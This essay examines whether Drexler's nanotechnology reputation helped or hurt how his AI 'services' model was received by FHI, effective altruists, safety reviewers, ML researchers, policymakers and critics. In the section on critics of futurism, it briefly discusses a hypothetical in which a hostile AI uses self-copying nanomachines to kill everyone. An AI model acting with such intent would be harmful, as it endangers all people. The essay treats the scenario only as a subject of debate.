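Drexler got into FHI through nanotechnology, arriving as a visitor and lecturing on the subject. Sandberg's history of the institute introduces him as "the father of nanotechnology and a pioneer of exploratory engineering" and credits him with contributing greatly to the group's general thinking about engineering and technological systems. FHI hired two other people, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

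Chemists' scorn for Drexler's nanotechnology work probably mattered little at FHI. The institute looked for important subjects that other academics neglected, and Sandberg recalls that many of its topics had once met with "sneers of derision". He also writes that advances in protein engineering and AI may make Drexler's original goal, atomically precise manufacturing, important sooner than many people expect.

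Drexler also shared a history with some of the people at FHI. *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, a post introducing two essays about a 1990s online group of techno-optimist libertarians, lists Drexler, Bostrom and Robin Hanson among the group's prominent members. Hanson later became an FHI research associate. Oxford may have welcomed Drexler partly because of these old connections, though his standing among the Extropians presumably came from nanotechnology too.

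Once Drexler was at FHI, people could introduce him by his affiliation with the institute. Alexander's 2019 review, *Book Review*, leaves out his earlier career and describes him as a researcher who works alongside Bostrom. Drexler seemed amused by his new identity. He told his London audience in 2018 that his card said "philosophy", so he supposed he was officially a philosopher according to Oxford.

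The evidence that Drexler's reputation helped him at FHI is fairly strong. His reputation helped his AI work indirectly, by getting him a post among people who were already arguing about superintelligence.

### Effective altruists

Effective altruists gave Drexler a conference platform and presented his nanotechnology work as a credential. His profile on the Effective Altruism website calls him "best known as a pioneering nanotechnology researcher and author" and describes his 1981 paper and *Nanosystems* before his AI research, although the job title at the top mentions AI. *Eric Drexler, Academic Visitor* (2014), a notice from Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives atomically precise manufacturing as the reason for consulting him that year. So people in the movement were treating him as an expert on nanotechnology before he published his first report on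 AI.

The clearest statement that his record lowers trust also comes from this audience. When *How and why to read Drexler on AI* appeared on the EA Forum, a reader objected that Drexler's earlier predictions had gone very poorly. The reader cited an evaluation of 30-year predictions that seven futurists made in 1995, in which Drexler came last. By the reader's account, he had predicted that by 2026 there would be:

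- complete molecular assemblers
- a way to revive people frozen after death
- uploaded minds, meaning human minds running on computers
- a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system.

The reader asked why people should still be interested in anyone with this record. The evaluation is probably one of the two essays on the Extropians, the one that looks back at predictions Drexler and six others made in 1995.

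The essay's author, who appears in the discussion as Owen, replied that he was not asking anyone to defer to Drexler. He said that Drexler's strength was reasoning about the shape of future technologies, which seldom involves dates, and that after 30 years Drexler is in some ways a different person. Owen also argued that if everything on the list came true within another 30 years, Drexler would have been wrong by only a factor of two. The critic offered to eat a hat if more than one of the predictions came true in that time.

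Owen's last argument is weak because it relies on events that have not happened, and for now the forecasts are wrong. According to the essay *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler expected in 1986 that assemblers would arrive within 30 years, by 2016. Its author once thought that nanotechnology would probably exist if Americans had had good reason in 2001 to fear that al-Qaeda was researching it, but now doubts this. If even a frightened government might have failed, lack of support is a less convincing excuse for the forecast.

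A better defence is to separate when Drexler said a technology would arrive from what form he said it would take, although this protects some of his AI claims more than others. His failed forecasts suggest that he underestimates how long it takes to get from a possible machine to a working one. This is a reason to doubt his predictions that rival states will build defences that each can verify and that AI will multiply production a thousandfold. It has little bearing on his argument that a translation system needs no goals beyond translation, which readers can judge without trusting him.

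The critic also said that Drexler's arguments about the future had been persuasive and badly wrong. That claim is harder to establish, because nobody has shown that physics forbids the factories he proposed, even though none has been built.

Another reader pointed to a successful prediction from the same period. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler predicted that a worldwide hypertext system would be available within a decade, which hardly anyone else imagined in 1986, and the World Wide Web arrived in time. Drexler had worked on hypertext himself, so he may have judged its timing better than that of assemblers.

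The critic's main worry was that Drexler's failures had not reduced his authority in "these sort of circles". The critic thinks they should have, so the complaint is good evidence that most readers there don't think less of him for them. But his admirers in the discussion did not cite nanotechnology as a reason to trust him. Owen valued his overall vision of how technology develops. Another reader had recommended his work to someone trying to control AI by dividing up its tasks, and said his essay "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything" had changed their view of existential risk from AI more than anything since ChatGPT.

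Drexler's nanotechnology work helped him get a platform among effective altruists. It has since lowered at least one reader's trust in him, though that reader saw few signs that others felt the same way. The evidence that it helped is better, because it comes from the movement's own institutions, while the evidence that it hurt comes from one discussion.

### AI safety researchers

Ngo, McCluskey and Alexander each wrote a long review of Drexler's 2019 report the year it came out. Two of the three mention nanotechnology, and none counts it for or against his argument.

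| Reviewer | What he says about nanotechnology | Use he makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo | Drexler's preference for factories over self-copying machines has "clear parallels" with his AI model | Background for understanding the model |
| McCluskey | The AI model drops self-improvement much as the factories dropped self-copying | A possible explanation of Drexler's views |
| Alexander | Nothing | None |

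Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* mentions Drexler's nanotechnology work near the beginning, as "useful" context, and none of Ngo's objections refers back to it. McCluskey's *Drexler on AI Risk* gives the subject its own section. Both men published in January 2019, the month Drexler's report came out, which shows that other writers immediately drew the parallel between factories without replicators and AI without a self-improving agent.

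McCluskey thought nanotechnology had probably influenced Drexler's views. But he added that he could tell similar stories about mainstream AI researchers and about Yudkowsky, whose view he compared to science fiction in which one man saves or destroys the world. He concluded that these influences are little help in judging who is right.

He also used the comparison to find a weakness in Drexler's AI work. Most developers of nanotechnology would clearly prefer factories to free-living replicators, he wrote, because factories are safer and have few disadvantages. With AI, it is harder to tell whether agents would bring benefits that services lack, so developers' incentives are less clear. Drexler's earlier work gave this reader a specific reason to be cautious about the later work, without damaging Drexler's credibility.

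Three reviews are a small and biased sample. Anyone who had written Drexler off because of nanotechnology would be unlikely to read a 200-page report by him, let alone review it. The count is therefore evidence of how his past affected people who read the report, but not of how many others it put off.

Other comments about Drexler in this community also concern AI. In notes on an essay about tool AI, a reader called Eli described him as "more of an expert" than Holden Karnofsky, the philanthropist who had argued for tool AI in 2012. Eli did not say what the expertise consisted of. Alexander later found one of Yudkowsky's arguments strong enough to undo the effect of Drexler's on him, and nanotechnology played no part in the change. In *Links For February 2024*, he gave Drexler "lots of credit" for a report that had aged better than most AI futurism.

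Drexler told Alexander, some years before the 2019 review, that his work was getting a mixed reception. The substantive objections to the services model are enough to explain that. There is moderately strong evidence that his nanotechnology reputation made little difference to how AI safety researchers who read him judged his work. Its effect on how many people read him is unknown.

### Machine-learning researchers

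By 2018 Drexler had given talks on his model at OpenAI and DeepMind, so his reputation did not prevent leading AI companies from hearing him. According to Drexler, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg responded to the substance of his talk there, remarking that many accounts of dangerous AI assume "superintelligence without common sense". Drexler also found this assumption strange. On another occasion, a senior person at DeepMind told him that choosing the settings for a training run would always need human judgement. Drexler asked whether they took AI seriously. DeepMind later published a method that chose these settings better than people did.

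These anecdotes, which come from Drexler himself, show that researchers in industry were willing to argue with him, but an invitation to speak doesn't imply agreement. Direct testimony from university researchers is even scarcer, and none of it so far connects his nanotechnology with his AI work. The report's best-documented readers were in other communities, and several explanations for this have nothing to do with nanotechnology.

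Academics in machine learning read and cite conference and journal papers, but Drexler published a very long institutional report. According to Sandberg, FHI's members initially felt obliged to write papers that other academics would recognise, and they produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Large unrestricted grants later removed much of that pressure. Drexler could write at whatever length he liked, but this bypassed the usual route to academic readers.

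Drexler's reputation evidently did not prevent a peer-reviewed journal from publishing the paper on the timing of evolution that he co-wrote at FHI. The comparison with his AI work is rough, because he was one of four authors and biologists had less reason than chemists to remember his quarrel with Smalley.

Sandberg writes that AI practitioners doubted whether there was any real science in AI safety, and that FHI researchers began publishing at AI conferences partly to answer them. Drexler would have faced this doubt even without his history in nanotechnology.

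Drexler disagreed with the agent model of AI danger that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had made familiar. Ngo suggested that people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals, so researchers may be biased against other approaches even when they are equally good. Drexler's disagreement with the model helps explain his mixed reception among safety researchers, but it is a weaker explanation for machine-learning academics, few of whom had any stake in Bostrom's model. McCluskey thought that Drexler's approach should make AI researchers less hostile to safety work, because it relieved the pressure to call ordinary research dangerous. But machine-learning academics might equally have found it too similar to their own work to be worth reading.

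Bad timing may have limited interest in the report, which came out a month before GPT-2 and whose main examples soon looked old. Sandberg says it prefigured many later developments in language models, but a reader in early 2019 could not have known that. If timing was the main obstacle, interest should have grown as the technology caught up. Alexander's praise in 2024 fits this explanation, though he had also liked the report in 2019.

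Readers of Drexler's 2019 report found it repetitive, and complaints about his writing have continued. When *How and why to read Drexler on AI* appeared on LessWrong, commenters criticised a recent overview of his ideas as unreadable. One suspected that AI had written much of it, and another pointed out that Drexler had explained at the end that Claude summarised the core of his essays, after which he directed the revisions and edited the result. A third, who had taken part in the 2019 debate, complained that Drexler ignored important questions when others raised them. These readers had plenty of reasons to stop reading him that were unrelated to nanotechnology.

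For university researchers, the most important of these explanations are probably the format and the low standing of AI safety, because both would have applied whatever Drexler argued. Prejudice against a controversial nanotechnologist could also have contributed, but there is no good evidence that it did.

### Policy institutions

Sandberg lists eight FHI staff whom the UK Parliament invited to present their work, and Drexler is not among them. Bostrom also addressed a meeting at the United Nations, and Allan Dafoe spoke to a committee of the European Parliament. Drexler's absence from the list does not prove that officials found him too controversial, though it could be read that way.

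The list is weak evidence of that. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak and many more over its lifetime, so fewer than one in five received such an invitation. Several of those invited worked on subjects that governments already dealt with, such as pandemics. Drexler's 2019 report contained little that a parliamentary committee could have put into a bill.

In his later career, however, neither RAND Europe, which employs him, nor GovAI, which he advises, seems to regard his nanotechnology past as disqualifying. GovAI openly lists nanotechnology as part of his current work. It is unclear whether his reputation helped him get either position.

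Drexler seems to have thought that the subject of nanotechnology could be a handicap. He remarked in 2018 that people could no longer talk about it, and he advised showing policymakers milder technologies. Both comments were about which topics an audience will accept, and he did not say that officials distrusted him personally. If the topic was the problem, he could avoid most of the disadvantage by leaving it out, as he largely did in his strategy for abundance.

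There is weak evidence that Drexler's nanotechnology reputation did not keep him out of policy research, and almost no evidence about how government officials see him.

### Critics of futurism

Critics of futurism often treat nanotechnology and superintelligence as parts of one belief system. They usually direct their arguments about AI at other people, even though Drexler's association with both subjects would seem to expose him to this criticism more than most.

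One dispute concerns "diamondoid bacteria", tiny self-copying machines made of a diamond-like material. Yudkowsky has used them to illustrate how a hostile AI might kill everyone. In 2023 *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* started a debate on the EA Forum about whether they are feasible. The post warns that people who look up the term and find nothing will assume whoever used it was making things up. It then explains that scientists have studied a real subject related to the phrase, building diamond-like structures molecule by molecule, and calls Drexler's thesis an "impressive first theoretical pass" for 1991.

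Doubts about the diamondoid bacteria in Yudkowsky's scenario don't count against Drexler's model of AI as a collection of services. The scenario requires both an AI with a reason to kill people and nanomachines that can do it, and Drexler's AI work concerns the AI's reason. Someone can therefore think molecular machinery is impossible and still accept the services model, or expect molecular factories and still fear an AGI agent.

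The association between nanotechnology and AI may do more harm to nanotechnology than to AI. In the 1980s many people first heard of nanotechnology through grey goo, and some now encounter it as the weapon in stories about AI. People who find those stories absurd may dismiss Drexler's engineering too. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

Failed forecasts about nanotechnology have also become an argument against AI warnings. In a *Guardian* review of Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalled that Yudkowsky had once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but added that a serial doom-monger can still be right. Drexler has spent years disputing the assumption that superintelligence would be an agent of the kind Yudkowsky fears, so readers who apply the criticism to Drexler would be blaming him for an opponent's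 mistake.

The physicist Richard Jones discusses Drexler more directly in *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of Adam Becker's 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. Jones argued at a Foresight Institute meeting in San Francisco in 2005 that nanotechnology should be more like biology. Most people he met there believed that Drexler's machines would soon bring material abundance and end disease and ageing, and that intelligent machines would merge with humanity or surpass it. Twenty years later, Jones and Becker see the same hopes among the richest men in Silicon Valley, as part of what Becker calls "the ideology of technological salvation".

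Jones sees "close to zero progress" towards Drexler's version of nanotechnology. He rejects the excuse that American scientists suppressed the work, because other countries had no part in that quarrel. He argues that if a billion dollars a year for ten years would have been enough, Europe or the Far East would have spent it. But he calls Drexler "interestingly wrong" and thinks the American scientific establishment marginalised him unfairly.

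Some of this criticism does apply to Drexler's recent work. Jones and Becker object to the belief that every human problem is at root a technological one, and Drexler's case for peace depends on a vast increase in production. He doesn't fully share that belief, because he accepts that abundance would not satisfy a desire for power over others. Jones also argues that slow progress against diseases of the ageing brain shows the limits of a brisk engineering approach, since researchers first have to understand the messy details of biology. This is a fair warning against expecting automated research to bring quick cures.

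Jones does not, however, discuss the services model. He writes that a decade ago anyone discussing AGI would have assumed that it would have agency and some kind of consciousness. Around that time, Drexler was giving talks at FHI on how to use superintelligent problem-solving without creating such a machine. Jones knows Drexler's nanotechnology very well and has judged it more fairly than most critics, yet his account of AI does not allow for Drexler's argument. Drexler's older reputation may have hidden his newer work from Jones, though one review can't show that it did so for critics in general.
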